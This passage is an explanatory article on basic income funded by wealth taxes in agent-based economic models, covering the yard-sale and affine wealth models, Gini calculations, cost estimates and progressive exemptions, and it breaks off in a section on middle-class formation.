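# Basic income and progressive wealth taxes in agent-based models: effects on inequality, work and spending, and use as a response to AI job losses

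## What basic income, wealth taxes and agent-based models are

Basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, regardless of income or wealth, with no requirement to work. A wealth tax is a recurring tax on what a person owns minus what they owe. A government could adopt either policy alone, or combine them into a scheme that redistributes money from people with large fortunes to people with small ones. Economists study such schemes partly with agent-based models, which simulate many separate people or firms that follow rules and interact. Their combined actions produce the totals for the economy.

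Mureithi (2026) argues in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that artificial intelligence may let a small number of companies produce more with fewer workers, and that wages would then no longer spread the gains through the population. This concern has revived interest in combining basic income with wealth taxes. A basic income would replace part of the lost pay, and a wealth tax would collect money from people whose shares and other assets had risen in value.

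### The two policies

*About basic income*, from the educational charity Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), defines basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no need to show willingness to work. One-off grants and payments to households do not count. Paying in cash lets people decide what to buy. Proposals differ in the amount, the source of funding and the benefits that the payment would replace. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* uses "guaranteed income" for an unconditional payment that goes only to selected residents.

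*The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD*, a common reference from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines a net wealth tax as a recurring tax, usually annual, on a wide range of property after deducting the owner's debts. An ordinary property tax covers only land and buildings. Taxes on dividends or capital gains fall on the income from wealth, and inheritance taxes fall on its transfer. Twelve OECD members levied a net wealth tax on individuals in 1990, but only France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland did in 2017. Revenue is small, ranging in 2023 from 0.21% of GDP in Spain to 1.16% in Switzerland, according to Euronews (2025).

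A wealth tax is progressive if its average rate (the tax divided by the person's total wealth) rises with wealth. A flat wealth tax charges one rate on all wealth. A government can make the tax progressive by exempting wealth below a threshold or by charging higher rates on larger fortunes.

### One schedule, with an example

Write b for the basic income and T(w) for the tax on a person with wealth w. The person's net gain is

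b − T(w)

and the wealth at which T(w) equals b is the break-even wealth. People below it gain from the scheme and people above it pay for it.

If five households own 0, 10, 40, 150 and 800, or 1,000 in all, a flat 2% wealth tax raises 20, and the government pays 4 to each household. Break-even wealth is 4 / 0.02 = 200, which is also the average wealth. The two are always equal when a flat tax funds an equal payment and nothing else, because the payment is the tax rate times the average. In this example the average is far above the middle household's 40, so four of the five households gain.

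| Wealth before | Tax, flat 2% | Net gain | Wealth after | Tax, 2.67% above 100 | Net gain | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 | 4 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | +3.8 | 13.8 | 0 | +4 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.8 | +3.2 | 43.2 | 0 | +4 | 44 |
| 150 | 3 | +1 | 151 | 1.33 | +2.67 | 152.67 |
| 800 | 16 | −12 | 788 | 18.67 | −14.67 | 785.33 |
| Gini: 0.696 | | | 0.682 | | | 0.681 |

The Gini coefficient in the bottom row is a measure of inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it, take the gap in wealth between every two households, average the gaps, and divide by twice the average wealth:

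G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n²w̄)

Here n is the number of households and w̄ their average wealth. The ten pairs in the example differ by 3,480 in total. The double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 6,960, and the denominator is 2 × 25 × 200 = 10,000, so G is 0.696. (With only five households the formula cannot exceed 0.8. Its maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.)

After a flat tax at rate t and an equal payment b, a household with wealth w owns (1 − t)w + b. Everyone receives the same payment, so it doesn't affect the gap between any two households, and the tax multiplies each gap by 1 − t. Average wealth stays at 200 because the government returns all it collects. One round therefore multiplies the Gini coefficient by 1 − t, whatever the starting distribution. With a 2% tax, a Gini of 0.696 falls to 0.98 × 0.696 = 0.682.

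The flat tax alone would have left the coefficient unchanged, because it shrinks the gaps and the average in the same proportion. Levine and Singer (1970), in *The Mathematical Relation Between the Income Density Function*, also found that a proportional tax on incomes leaves inequality unchanged, but that its rate affects how a lump sum imposed afterwards changes inequality. The example also assumes that households keep their 4. If a household spends the payment, it is no wealthier at the end of the year, and the effect on inequality depends on who receives the money it spends.

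Suppose the government raises the same 20 by taxing only wealth above 100. The fourth household has 50 above that line and the fifth has 700, so the rate must be 20/750, or 2.67%. This tax is progressive, with an average rate of zero for the three poorest households, 0.9% for the fourth and 2.3% for the richest. Break-even wealth rises to 250. The Gini coefficient falls only to 0.681, hardly lower than under the flat tax, because the richest household owns 80% of the wealth and so already paid 80% of the flat tax. With the exemption, it pays 93%. Doubling the flat rate to 4% would lower the coefficient much more, to 0.668.

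If nothing else changed people's wealth, 35 rounds of the flat 2% scheme would halve the Gini coefficient. In simulated economies, wealth also changes between rounds. In the yard-sale model, for instance, random pairs of people make fair bets for a fraction of the poorer one's wealth, and luck keeps increasing inequality, which redistribution has to counteract. *Inequality, a scourge of the XXI century* (2020) simulates a scheme in which every agent pays a fixed share of its wealth at each step and gets back an equal part of the total. The Gini coefficient settles at a level that is lower when the tax rate is higher.

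### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the payment times the number of people who receive it, which is 20 in the example. The net cost counts only what households receive beyond what they pay in tax. The household with 150 pays 3 and receives 4, so its net gain is 1. The net gains add up to 4 + 3.8 + 3.2 + 1 = 12, and the richest household pays all of it.

Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, worked this out for a real country, with an income tax in place of a wealth tax. Their scheme pays £8,040 a year to each adult and £4,020 to each child, and taxes the income of net beneficiaries at 50%. A single adult breaks even at an income of about £16,080. The gross cost is £472 billion a year. Subtracting what people in effect pay to themselves leaves £139 billion, or 29.5% of the gross cost. Replacing £130 billion of existing benefits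 lowers this to about £10 billion. Shifting £35 billion of existing income tax from net beneficiaries to net contributors then raises it to about £45 billion, which is 2% of GDP and 9.5% of the gross cost.

The net cost depends heavily on the £130 billion. Widerquist and Arndt's scheme abolishes most means-tested benefits apart from housing support, as well as contributory benefits, which include most pensions and unemployment insurance. A government that kept all of these would face a net cost of £139 billion, or 6.2% of GDP. Even the £45 billion would require a tax on net contributors, and the article does not specify whether it should fall on income, wealth or something else. A wealth tax with the Swiss yield would cover a little over half of the £45 billion, and one with the Spanish yield about a tenth.

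Enami, Gentilini and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Basic Income Programs*, are more pessimistic about basic income in Brazil, Chile, India, Russia and South Africa. They replaced existing cash transfers and consumption subsidies with a basic income and calculated how far taxes would have to rise to keep poverty from increasing. The smallest rise was around 25%, in Brazil and Chile. This figure counts the higher taxes without subtracting the basic income that taxpayers get back, so it is not a net cost in Widerquist and Arndt's sense.

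The scheme's effect on incentives depends on marginal rates, not on either kind of cost. If the government in the example dropped the universal payment, gave 4, 3.8, 3.2 and 1 to the four poorer households, and took 12 from the richest, every household would end up exactly where the flat tax and the basic income leave it, but the budget would be 12 instead of 20. If the government applied the same schedule to any level of wealth, an extra unit of wealth would still cost its owner 0.02 in tax or lost benefit. That marginal rate affects decisions to save, and the corresponding rate on earnings affects decisions to work. In the UK scheme, the marginal rate on earnings is 50% for net beneficiaries, but it exceeds 85% over a small range of income for some people who also lose housing benefit as they earn more.

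### How the models work

Widerquist and Arndt used a tax-benefit model, which applies tax and benefit rules to each household in a survey of real households, in this case the UK's for 2019–20. The researcher calibrates the results against the payments people report, then changes a rule and recalculates for the same households. The calculation leaves out any change in how much people work or save in response. Enami and colleagues, who did the same kind of calculation, call it an accounting framework and consider it a reasonable approximation for the short run.

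A life-cycle model includes people's responses. Households plan work and saving over their lives, and prices adjust until markets clear. Daruich and Fernández (2020), cited by Enami and colleagues, used such a model to simulate a basic income equal to the poverty line. The taxes that paid for it reduced saving and investment in skills, so tax rates had to rise further over time. A tax-benefit model would not have captured this effect. The life-cycle result depends on the assumption that households solve a difficult planning problem well.

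Agent-based models don't have to assume that people plan well or that markets clear. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) reviews the method.

1. The modeller creates a population of agents and gives each a starting state, such as an amount of cash.
2. The modeller writes rules of behaviour. These can be as general as seeking greater utility or as specific as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels".
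3. The program lets the agents act and deal with one another, and updates their states.
4. It repeats this many times and records the totals, for example output or the Gini coefficient.
5. The modeller runs the whole thing again with different random numbers, because one run shows only what follows from one starting point and one series of chance events.

In an agent-based model, no equation fixes the totals in advance. The best-known illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. In Axtell and Farmer's version, agents of two colours live on a 50-by-50 grid, and each moves if fewer than three of its eight neighbours share its colour. The grid ends up highly segregated, although no agent prefers that. An agent-based economy may likewise settle near an equilibrium, but only if the agents' behaviour takes it there. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026)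 adds that such models trace an economy's path through transitions and crises, whereas much traditional work describes only the steady state.

*From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with a basic income and a progressive wealth tax. Twenty households take turns choosing a low, medium or high amount of work and of consumption. A household's cash rises by its pay and falls by its spending. A firm turns the labour into goods, raises its price if the household wanted more than the firm produced, and moves the wage towards the value of an extra unit of labour. The government then pays the household a fixed basic income and taxes its cash. Households with cash far below the average pay no tax, those in the middle pay a base rate, and those far above pay twice that rate. The researchers ran the model 30 times, for 150 rounds each. They were studying how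 opinions form, not testing the policy.

This model sets the payment and the tax rate separately, so the government's receipts may not match what it pays out, which matters for any question about funding. Stock-flow-consistent models exclude such gaps because every payment is someone's receipt and every debt is someone's asset.

How far an agent-based result can be trusted depends on what the modeller has checked it against. Axtell and Farmer distinguish three kinds of model: toy models that illustrate a mechanism, models that reproduce aggregate economic data, and models that use data on individuals to set the agents' behaviour. They describe work on the third kind as still at an early stage. The yard-sale model is a toy model. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which describes software for simulating whole economies, cites a more empirical agent-based model whose short-term forecasts are competitive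 with those of standard statistical and equilibrium models.

### Kinds of agent

Many agents follow fixed rules that the modeller has written by hand. Experts have to recalibrate these rules for every new setting, according to *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Other agents use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, scores the results against a goal, and comes to favour the actions that score well. This requires less knowledge of how people behave but far more data and computing.

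The newest kind is the language-model agent, a simulated person whose decisions come from a large language model. The modeller describes the person and the situation in words, and the language model returns a choice. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), one advantage is that these agents can process a policy announcement as text, while older kinds work from numbers. *LLM Economist* (2025) tests tax schedules on simulated workers of this kind. Its teachers remain satisfied over a wide range of working hours, and its entrepreneurs become sensitive to tax above 50 hours a week.

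Modellers often mix these approaches. In the model by Hashimoto and colleagues, households run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. It chooses only between low, medium and high, and ranges set by hand turn each choice into quantities of work and goods. In *EconAI*, a formula can adjust the language model's answer so that a pessimistic household spends less and is more willing to work. If simulated people in such a model work less after they receive a basic income, the cause may lie in the language model's training text or in the modeller's code. Checking whether the response is realistic requires data on real people.

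## How wealth concentrates in simulated economies, and how a tax paid back equally stops it

In the simplest agent-based economies, each agent owns some wealth, random pairs of agents trade, and each trade moves a little wealth from one to the other. There are no firms, wages or language models. Physicists have done much of the work on these asset exchange models, which resemble models of gas molecules exchanging energy when they collide. All the agents follow the same rule, with no differences in talent, effort or patience, so any inequality that appears must come from the trading itself.

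### Why fair bets concentrate wealth

In the yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002, the amount at stake in a trade is a fraction β of the poorer trader's wealth:

Δw = β × min(w₁, w₂)

A fair coin decides which trader gains this amount and which loses it. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) interprets the transfer as the result of a mistake. Two people who swap goods of equal value stay as wealthy as they were, but if one misjudges the price, some wealth changes hands. The stake depends on the poorer trader's wealth because most people risk less than they own.

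If β is 0.2 and an agent always meets richer partners, each trade multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. A gain and a loss, in either order, leave it with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting wealth. If the agent wins half of 100 trades, it ends with 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of what it started with.

Two trades have four equally likely results: 1.44, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.64. Their average is exactly 1, so the bets are still fair, even though three of the four results are losses. With more trades, the typical result gets worse, but the average stays at 1 because a shrinking share of sequences produces ever larger gains.

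The richer trader risks a much smaller share of their wealth. If someone with 1,000 trades with someone with 10, the stake is 2, which is 0.2% of the larger fortune and 20% of the smaller. The richer trader can therefore survive a longer run of losses, as Boghosian and colleagues explain.

*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) illustrates the trap with two agents who share a total wealth of 1. Each agent's wealth moves randomly between 0 and 1, in steps proportional to its distance from the nearer end. An agent with wealth close to 0 gains or loses only a tiny amount at each step, so it needs a long series of gains to move away from 0.

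Other exchange rules give different results. If the stake is a fraction of the loser's wealth, the richer agent has more to lose, and the two agents stay near an equal split. If the stake is a fraction of the pair's average wealth, a large population settles at a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Wagner considers both rules less realistic than the yard-sale rule because they let poor agents make large profits from rich ones, but concedes that modellers have chosen their exchange rules somewhat arbitrarily and with little support from data.

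Boghosian and colleagues cite a proof that, under the yard-sale rule, the Gini coefficient never falls and approaches 1, where one agent owns everything. In *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models*, Banzhaf (2020) simulated 1,000 agents who began with equal wealth, and their Gini coefficient also climbed towards 1. (An artificial chemistry is a simulation in which agents behave like molecules that react when they meet.) Smaller stakes slow the rise, but the Gini coefficient still approaches 1.

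### A pull toward the average

Now suppose that after each round of trades the government takes a share r of everyone's wealth and divides the money equally. As in the example with five households, each payment is then r times the average wealth w̄. The net change for an agent with wealth w is

rw̄ − rw = r(w̄ − w)

When the tax is paid back equally, everyone's wealth moves the same fraction of the way toward the average. Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, also describe the scheme this way and point out that it needs no outside funding.

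This scheme is a basic income funded by a flat wealth tax, although the physics papers rarely use the term. Boghosian and colleagues call it redistribution. Banzhaf also divides wealth tax revenue among all agents, but mentions a guaranteed basic income only as something a government might combine with the tax. Many basic income proposals fix the payment, but here it is always r times average wealth, so it rises and falls with that average and isn't guaranteed to cover anyone's needs.

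If bets are fair, any positive tax rate stops one agent from ending up with everything. Wagner notes that as an agent's wealth approaches zero, so does its tax, but the payment it receives stays at rw̄, the tax rate times average wealth. The Gini coefficient then settles at the level where redistribution offsets the concentration caused by trading.

The balance depends on the size of the tax relative to the size of the bets. If r is the tax rate per trade, the quantity that matters is

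χ = r / β²

Doubling the stakes therefore has the same long-run effect on inequality as cutting the tax to a quarter. Boghosian and colleagues solved the model numerically for small stakes and found that a simple formula fits the long-run Gini coefficient closely:

G ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.37 χ^0.594)

With stakes of 10%, a tax of 0.01% per trade gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.87, a tax of 0.1% gives 0.62, and a tax of 1% gives 0.30. As equality increases, lowering the coefficient further takes larger tax increases. The tax rate that gives a coefficient of 0.25 is more than six times the rate that gives 0.50.

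### When wealth gives an advantage

Rich people often get higher returns on their investments and pay less interest on their loans. To represent this, Boghosian and colleagues bias the coin in favour of the richer trader, which they call wealth-attained advantage. The richer trader's chance of winning becomes

½ + ½ζβ(w₁ − w₂)/w̄

where w₁ is the richer trader's wealth, w₂ is the poorer trader's, and ζ measures the strength of the advantage. Two equally wealthy traders still have even odds. If ζ is 0.05 and the stakes are 10%, a trader who is richer than the other by twice the average wealth wins 50.5% of the time.

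Even such a small edge can overcome the pull toward the average. If χ is greater than ζ, the richest agent's share of total wealth shrinks toward zero as the population grows. If ζ is greater than χ, a vanishingly small group holds a finite share of everything, no matter how large the population is. That share is

1 − χ/ζ

so with χ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.4 the group owns half of all wealth. The other agents share the rest among themselves, more or less unequally. Boghosian and colleagues compare the change at ζ = χ to a phase transition in physics, and they use the terms "wealth condensation" and "oligarchy" for the state beyond it. They also ran simulations with 64, 128, 256 and 512 agents. The richest agent's share came closer to the formula as the number of agents rose.

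In an earlier model by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer trader had the same advantage however small the wealth gap, and the economy jumped straight to complete oligarchy at the threshold. When the advantage grows with the gap, the top group's share of wealth rises gradually from zero. A government just below the tax rate needed to prevent oligarchy would then face an oligarchy that holds a small share of wealth instead of all of it.

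Any tax rate prevents condensation when bets are fair, but when they favor the richer agent, the rate must exceed a definite value to prevent a top group from forming. A lower rate only limits that group's share of wealth. Boghosian and colleagues suggest that a wealth Gini coefficient above 0.6 probably indicates condensation unless redistribution is very low. By their account, most countries lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The model leaves out the possibility that some people earn persistently higher returns at any level of wealth, which could also concentrate wealth.

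### How well the model fits data on real households

The yard-sale model has no debt, but about 10.9% of US households owed more than they owned in 2016. *The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) adds a fixed amount to both agents' wealth before each trade, applies the yard-sale rule with the advantage for the richer agent, and then subtracts the same amount. An agent can therefore lose more than it owns and go into debt. The model has three adjustable numbers: the redistribution rate χ, the advantage ζ, and the largest possible debt.

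Li and colleagues fitted the model to the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve conducts every three years. The survey excludes people on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, so the researchers added them. For each of the ten surveys from 1989 to 2016, they searched for the three numbers that best reproduced the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share of total wealth held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The average error was below 0.16%. Four of the ten fits are below.

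| Survey | χ | ζ | Gini, data | Gini, model | Wealth held by the condensed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.790 | 0.792 | 23.6% |
| 1998 | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 31.4% |
| 2007 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.816 | 0.818 | 32.5% |
| 2016 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.859 | 0.862 | 29.7% |

In all ten years the advantage exceeded redistribution, and the condensed group held between 22% and 32% of all wealth. On the model's terms, the US was past the threshold for the whole period. (The last column is slightly larger than 1 − χ/ζ because it allows for debt.)

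On the 2013 data, adding the advantage improved the model's fit at the top of the distribution, and adding debt improved it at the bottom. Polk and Boghosian fitted the same model to surveys of 14 European countries from 2008 to 2010, with average errors between 0.15% and 0.48%. All 14 countries were near the threshold, and all but the Netherlands were slightly past it.

A close fit is limited evidence for the mechanism, because a Lorenz curve is smooth and three numbers chosen afresh for each survey could reproduce it even if real wealth concentrates for other reasons. The fits also assume that the distribution had settled by every survey year, although the best-fitting values of χ and ζ kept changing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that χ and ζ partly substitute for each other, since more advantage has much the same effect as less redistribution. In Europe, the fitted χ is nearly ten times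 as high for Spain as for Germany, which is hard to explain by tax policy.

χ also doesn't measure an actual wealth tax. The US had no wealth tax in these years, so the fitted value of χ must reflect everything that moves households toward the average, including other taxes, public benefits and perhaps wages. The data therefore support the general idea that concentration and redistribution work against each other, but we can't use them to work out what rate of wealth tax would take a country back across the threshold.

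### A model with an exact solution

The yard-sale equations have no simple solution because each agent's stakes depend on everyone else's wealth. Barros, Martins and Anteneodo (2026), in *A Fokker–Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model*, study a simpler economy without trading, based on a model by de Oliveira. Each step has three parts.

1. Growth: each agent's wealth is multiplied by its own random factor, which averages 1.05 and has a standard deviation of 0.1.
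2. Tax: the government takes a share A of the resulting wealth.
3. Payment: the government divides all the revenue equally.

Suppose an agent has wealth of 100 in an economy where the average is 200 and the tax rate is 1%. If its wealth grows by a factor of 1.15, it has 115 and pays 1.15 in tax. Average wealth has grown to 210, so each agent receives an equal share of the revenue, 2.10, and this agent ends up with 115.95. If the factor is 0.95 instead, it ends up with 96.15. Divided by the new average, these amounts are 0.552 and 0.458. Their mean is 0.505, up from the agent's initial 0.5. The increase of 0.005 is the pull toward the average, A(1 − y), where A is the tax rate and y is the agent's initial wealth divided by average wealth.

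Luck spreads the agents out, and its strength is

D = ½(0.1/1.05)² = 0.0045

Long-run inequality depends on a single number that compares the pull with the luck:

α = A / (D(1 − A)²)

The factor (1 − A)² appears because the tax also takes a share of the random gains and losses. A 1% tax gives α = 2.25.

In each step, luck raises the average of y² by about 2D(1 − A)² times its current value, and the scheme lowers it by about 2A times its excess over 1. These changes cancel when the average is α/(α − 1), which makes the variance of relative wealth 1/(α − 1), or 0.80 for a 1% tax. If α is 1 or less, which corresponds to a tax of about 0.45% or less, the variance is infinite.

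Barros and colleagues also derive the full long-run distribution, which is an inverse-gamma distribution:

P(y) = K y^(−2−α) e^(−α/y)

K is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential factor is tiny when y is close to zero because everyone keeps receiving the payment, so almost no one is destitute. For large y the power of y dominates. With α = 2.25, each doubling of wealth in this range cuts the number of people above that level to about a tenth. Simulations with 10,000 agents match the formula closely.

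The Gini coefficient of this distribution is

G = 1 − 2I(α + 1, α)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at one half, a standard function in statistics. The expression is close to 1/√(π(α + ¼)), so quadrupling the tax roughly halves the coefficient. The formulas give these results:

| Tax per step | α | Long-run Gini | Time constant, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.11 | 0.48 | 980 |
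| 1% | 2.25 | 0.36 | 90 |
| 2% | 4.59 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 4% | 9.57 | 0.18 | 14 |

The time constant is the number of steps the variance takes to move about 63% of the way to its long-run value. Low tax rates reduce inequality less and take longer to do so.

These results depend on the payment. A flat tax alone leaves agents' relative wealth unchanged, so if the government collected the tax but paid nothing back, the random factors would keep making their wealth more unequal. Agents who start out equal would reach a Gini coefficient of about 0.50 after 100 steps and 0.97 after 1,000, whatever the tax rate, according to the formula that Barros and colleagues derive for this case.

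The tax rates in the first column of the table are per step of the model, and we can't read them as annual rates without measuring how much luck changes real fortunes in a year. Growth of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% looks like a plausible annual return, but the researchers did not estimate these numbers from household data. The result is sensitive to the amount of luck, because D depends on the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 20% instead of 10%, a 1% tax would leave a Gini coefficient of about 0.61 instead of 0.36, and bringing it back to 0.36 would take a tax of nearly 4%.

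Data on real wealth give another reason for caution. Li and colleagues used a baseline model with the same inverse-gamma distribution as Barros and colleagues' model. Its average error on the 2013 US data was about 2%, compared with about 0.1% for the affine wealth model. It gave poorer households too much wealth and described the richest badly. Barros and colleagues' formula needs a tax of only about 0.06% per step to produce a Gini coefficient of 0.85, near the US figure. Raising the tax from 0.06% to 0.5% reduces inequality greatly in the formula, but this is in the range where the model fits worst.

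Under a 1% tax, the yard-sale model with 10% stakes and no advantage for the rich gives a Gini coefficient of 0.30, fairly close to the 0.36 in the model without trading. Under a 0.1% tax, the results differ more, at 0.62 and 0.78 respectively. Rich agents in the yard-sale model can bet only as much as their poorer partners can afford, while luck affects the whole of every fortune in the model without trading.

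### Why taxing gains often fails in these models

A government could tax increases in wealth instead of wealth itself. Banzhaf compared the two in the simulated economy of 1,000 agents, where the stake in each trade is a random percentage of the poorer agent's wealth. Every ten iterations, agents who had become richer paid tax on their gain, and agents who had become poorer paid nothing. Banzhaf tested flat rates of 5%, 30% and 60%, and rates that rose to a maximum of 45%, 60% or 75%. The revenue went to everyone in some runs and, in others with a 30% tax, only to agents who had lost wealth. Who received the revenue made little difference in the long run.

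All of these taxes slowed the concentration of wealth, but none came close to preserving the agents' initial equality. With a top rate of 75%, the richest 1% had about 10% of all wealth after 100,000 iterations, and the poorer half had about 8%.

The wealth tax was far more effective, although Banzhaf applied it only a tenth as often. At a rate of 30%, the distribution soon stabilised, and the richest 1% held about 2.5% of wealth. Doubling the rate to 60% had little further effect. At 5%, the Gini coefficient stayed around 0.35. A 1% wealth tax had about the same effect as a 60% flat tax on gains.

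The reason is that the stakes are small compared with a rich agent's wealth. In the earlier example, an agent with 1,000 trades with an agent with 10 and gains 2 if it wins. A 60% tax on that gain takes 1.2, while a 1% wealth tax takes about 10. As inequality grows, the poor have less to lose, so the gains of the rich shrink relative to their fortunes and a tax on those gains raises less. A tax on gains also leaves existing fortunes untouched.

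Wagner reaches a similar conclusion by algebra for a tax that also compensates losses. If the government takes half of every gain and refunds half of every loss, a bet of 20% becomes a bet of 10%. A gain followed by a loss then leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the starting wealth instead of 0.96, so the agent still becomes poorer, but more slowly. In Wagner's simulations, a 50% tax of this kind with stakes of 25% produced the same path as no tax with stakes of 12.5%, and only a wealth tax stopped wealth from concentrating.

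Wagner relies on earlier work for the claim that a tax on gains alone, without refunds for losses, also fails to prevent condensation. Banzhaf's simulations are consistent with this, but they ran for a limited number of iterations, so they show slow and substantial concentration and can't establish the final state.

"Income" in these models is the rise in an agent's wealth from trading, so a tax on it resembles a capital gains tax that people pay every year whether or not they sell. The result doesn't apply to taxes on wages, which the models don't contain. The equivalence between 1% and 60% also depends on how often the government collects each tax and how fast the agents trade. Banzhaf's stronger conclusion, that income tax is overrated as a remedy for inequality, goes beyond what such a model can support. There is better support for the mechanism behind it, which is that taxing only gains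 does little to reduce inequality when gains are small relative to existing fortunes.

Rich people may not have enough cash to pay a wealth tax, a practical problem that the simulations leave out. Banzhaf proposes keeping the income tax, counting it as an advance payment on the wealth tax, and giving owners who have to sell assets extra time to pay.

### An economy in which nobody works or produces

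The main results do not come from keeping total wealth fixed, as the yard-sale model does, even though real economies create wealth. The economists Gallegati, Keen, Lux and Ormerod, whom Banzhaf quotes, called it "a fundamental fallacy" to build economic models on the assumption that exchange conserves the total. Banzhaf replies that the model is about relative wealth, which growth in the total need not affect. Polk and Boghosian cite earlier work in which adding growth to the yard-sale model left the long-run shape of the distribution unchanged. The model by Barros and colleagues already includes growth, with wealth rising by 5% a step.

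The more serious problem is that agents never respond to the policy. In the growth model, the modellers set the average growth factor at 1.05 whether the tax is 0 or 4%. Suppose people reacted to a 1% tax by saving and investing less, and the factor fell to 1.04. The long-run Gini coefficient would hardly change, rising from 0.356 to 0.359, but average wealth after 50 steps would be 38% lower than with a factor of 1.05.

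Like the five households in the earlier example, the agents save every payment they receive. The share of an extra unit of income that a real household spends is its propensity to consume. Suppose everyone spends a share c of the payment, and the money ends up with other households in proportion to their wealth, for example as profits for the owners of businesses. The net change for a household is then

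−Aw + (1 − c)Aw̄ + cAw = (1 − c)A(w̄ − w)

The pull toward the average keeps the same form, but its strength falls from A to (1 − c)A. If households spend half the payment, a 1% tax works like a 0.5% tax, and the long-run Gini coefficient is about 0.48 instead of 0.36. If the money they spent reached all households equally, perhaps as wages, the pull would keep its full strength.

If the government keeps half the tax revenue and pays out the rest, the equation for the pull implies that relative wealth moves toward the average only about half as fast. If it keeps all the revenue, relative wealth doesn't move toward the average at all, unless the services it provides help poorer people to save. This contradicts Banzhaf's suggestion that a government could keep part of the revenue without affecting the distribution.

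Leaving out work may bias the models in the opposite direction. Wagner notes that people with little wealth build it up mainly from wages, while the wealth of the rich comes largely from assets. Like the equal payment, savings from wages add wealth even to households that start with nothing. A model without wages may therefore exaggerate how far wealth would concentrate if the government did nothing. It also can't show whether people who receive the payment would work less and so save less.

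Boghosian and colleagues write that their model needs production, consumption and more sophisticated forms of redistribution before it is ready for use in public policy.

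## How exemptions, rising rates and targeted payments change the result

Real wealth taxes usually exempt small fortunes, and many real benefits go only to people who have little. A flat tax with an equal payment has neither feature. *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach* (Lima, Vieira and Anteneodo, 2020) models a tax that can take a larger share of wealth from the rich than from the poor. Its agents trade by the yard-sale rule and receive equal payments. Other modellers kept the flat tax and changed who receives the money.

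### Two kinds of progressive tax

An agent with wealth w pays r × g(w), where r is a rate and g describes how the tax depends on wealth. A flat tax has g(w) = w. With an exemption w₀, the function becomes

g(w) = max(w − w₀, 0)

so agents below w₀ pay nothing and the others pay only on the excess. Their average rate is r(1 − w₀/w), which rises with wealth, so any exemption above zero makes the tax progressive.

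The second kind is a power-law tax:

g(w) = w^α

The average tax rate is now r × w^(α−1). (Barros and colleagues use α for something else.) The tax is progressive if α is above 1, flat if α is 1, and regressive if α is below 1. If α is 2, someone with twice the wealth pays four times the tax. If α is 0, everyone pays the same amount and gets it back, so wealth concentrates as if there were no tax.

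### Fixing the payment or fixing the rate

An exemption removes part of the tax base, so the government can either raise the rate to keep the payment constant or keep the rate constant and let the payment shrink. Lima and colleagues studied both options. In the example with five households, who own 0, 10, 40, 150 and 800, the two options already give different results after one round.

| Exemption | Rate needed to pay 4 each | Gini | Payment at a 2% rate | Gini |
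|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.682 | 4 | 0.682 |
| 100 | 2.67% | 0.681 | 3 | 0.684 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.680 | 1.6 | 0.690 |

Raising the exemption lowers the Gini coefficient if the payment is fixed, because the tax moves onto the richest household, but raises it if the tax rate is fixed, because the exemption also cuts taxes for the rich. At a 2% rate, an exemption of 100 saves the five households 0, 0.2, 0.8, 2 and 2. The average saving is 1, so everyone's payment falls by 1. Overall, the two richest households gain 1 each and the other three lose.

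The long-run results follow the same pattern. Lima and colleagues solved the equation for the wealth distribution numerically, after checking it against simulations with 10,000 agents. When they fixed the payment, raising the exemption lowered the Gini coefficient, especially where redistribution was strong. When they fixed the tax rate, raising the exemption barely changed the coefficient and even increased it. They conclude that a government with a fixed rate should make the exemption smaller.

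The power-law tax reduced inequality in both cases, and revenue probably explains this too. Average wealth is 1 in the model's units, and for any unequal distribution with an average of 1, the average of w^α grows as α rises above 1. A steeper power-law tax therefore collects more money at a fixed r, while a higher exemption collects less.

Raising the rate can't always make up for a higher exemption. As the exemption approaches a limit, the rate needed to fund the fixed payment grows without bound. The tax then takes nearly all wealth above the exemption, so raising the rate further brings in almost no more revenue. The limit was about 2.5 times average wealth with weak redistribution and 1.1 times with strong redistribution, because strong redistribution leaves few agents with much more than average wealth.

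An exemption can be much higher where wealth is highly concentrated. *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (2016) estimates that a progressive tax of 1–2% on the capital of 1% of households would bring US inequality below its 2012 level in every scenario considered. The estimate excludes the costs of the tax and any distortions it causes.

### Whether a middle class forms

Under a flat tax, most agents in the yard-sale model own less than the average, and a few own much more. With a fixed payment and a rising exemption, Lima and colleagues found three other shapes of the wealth distribution.

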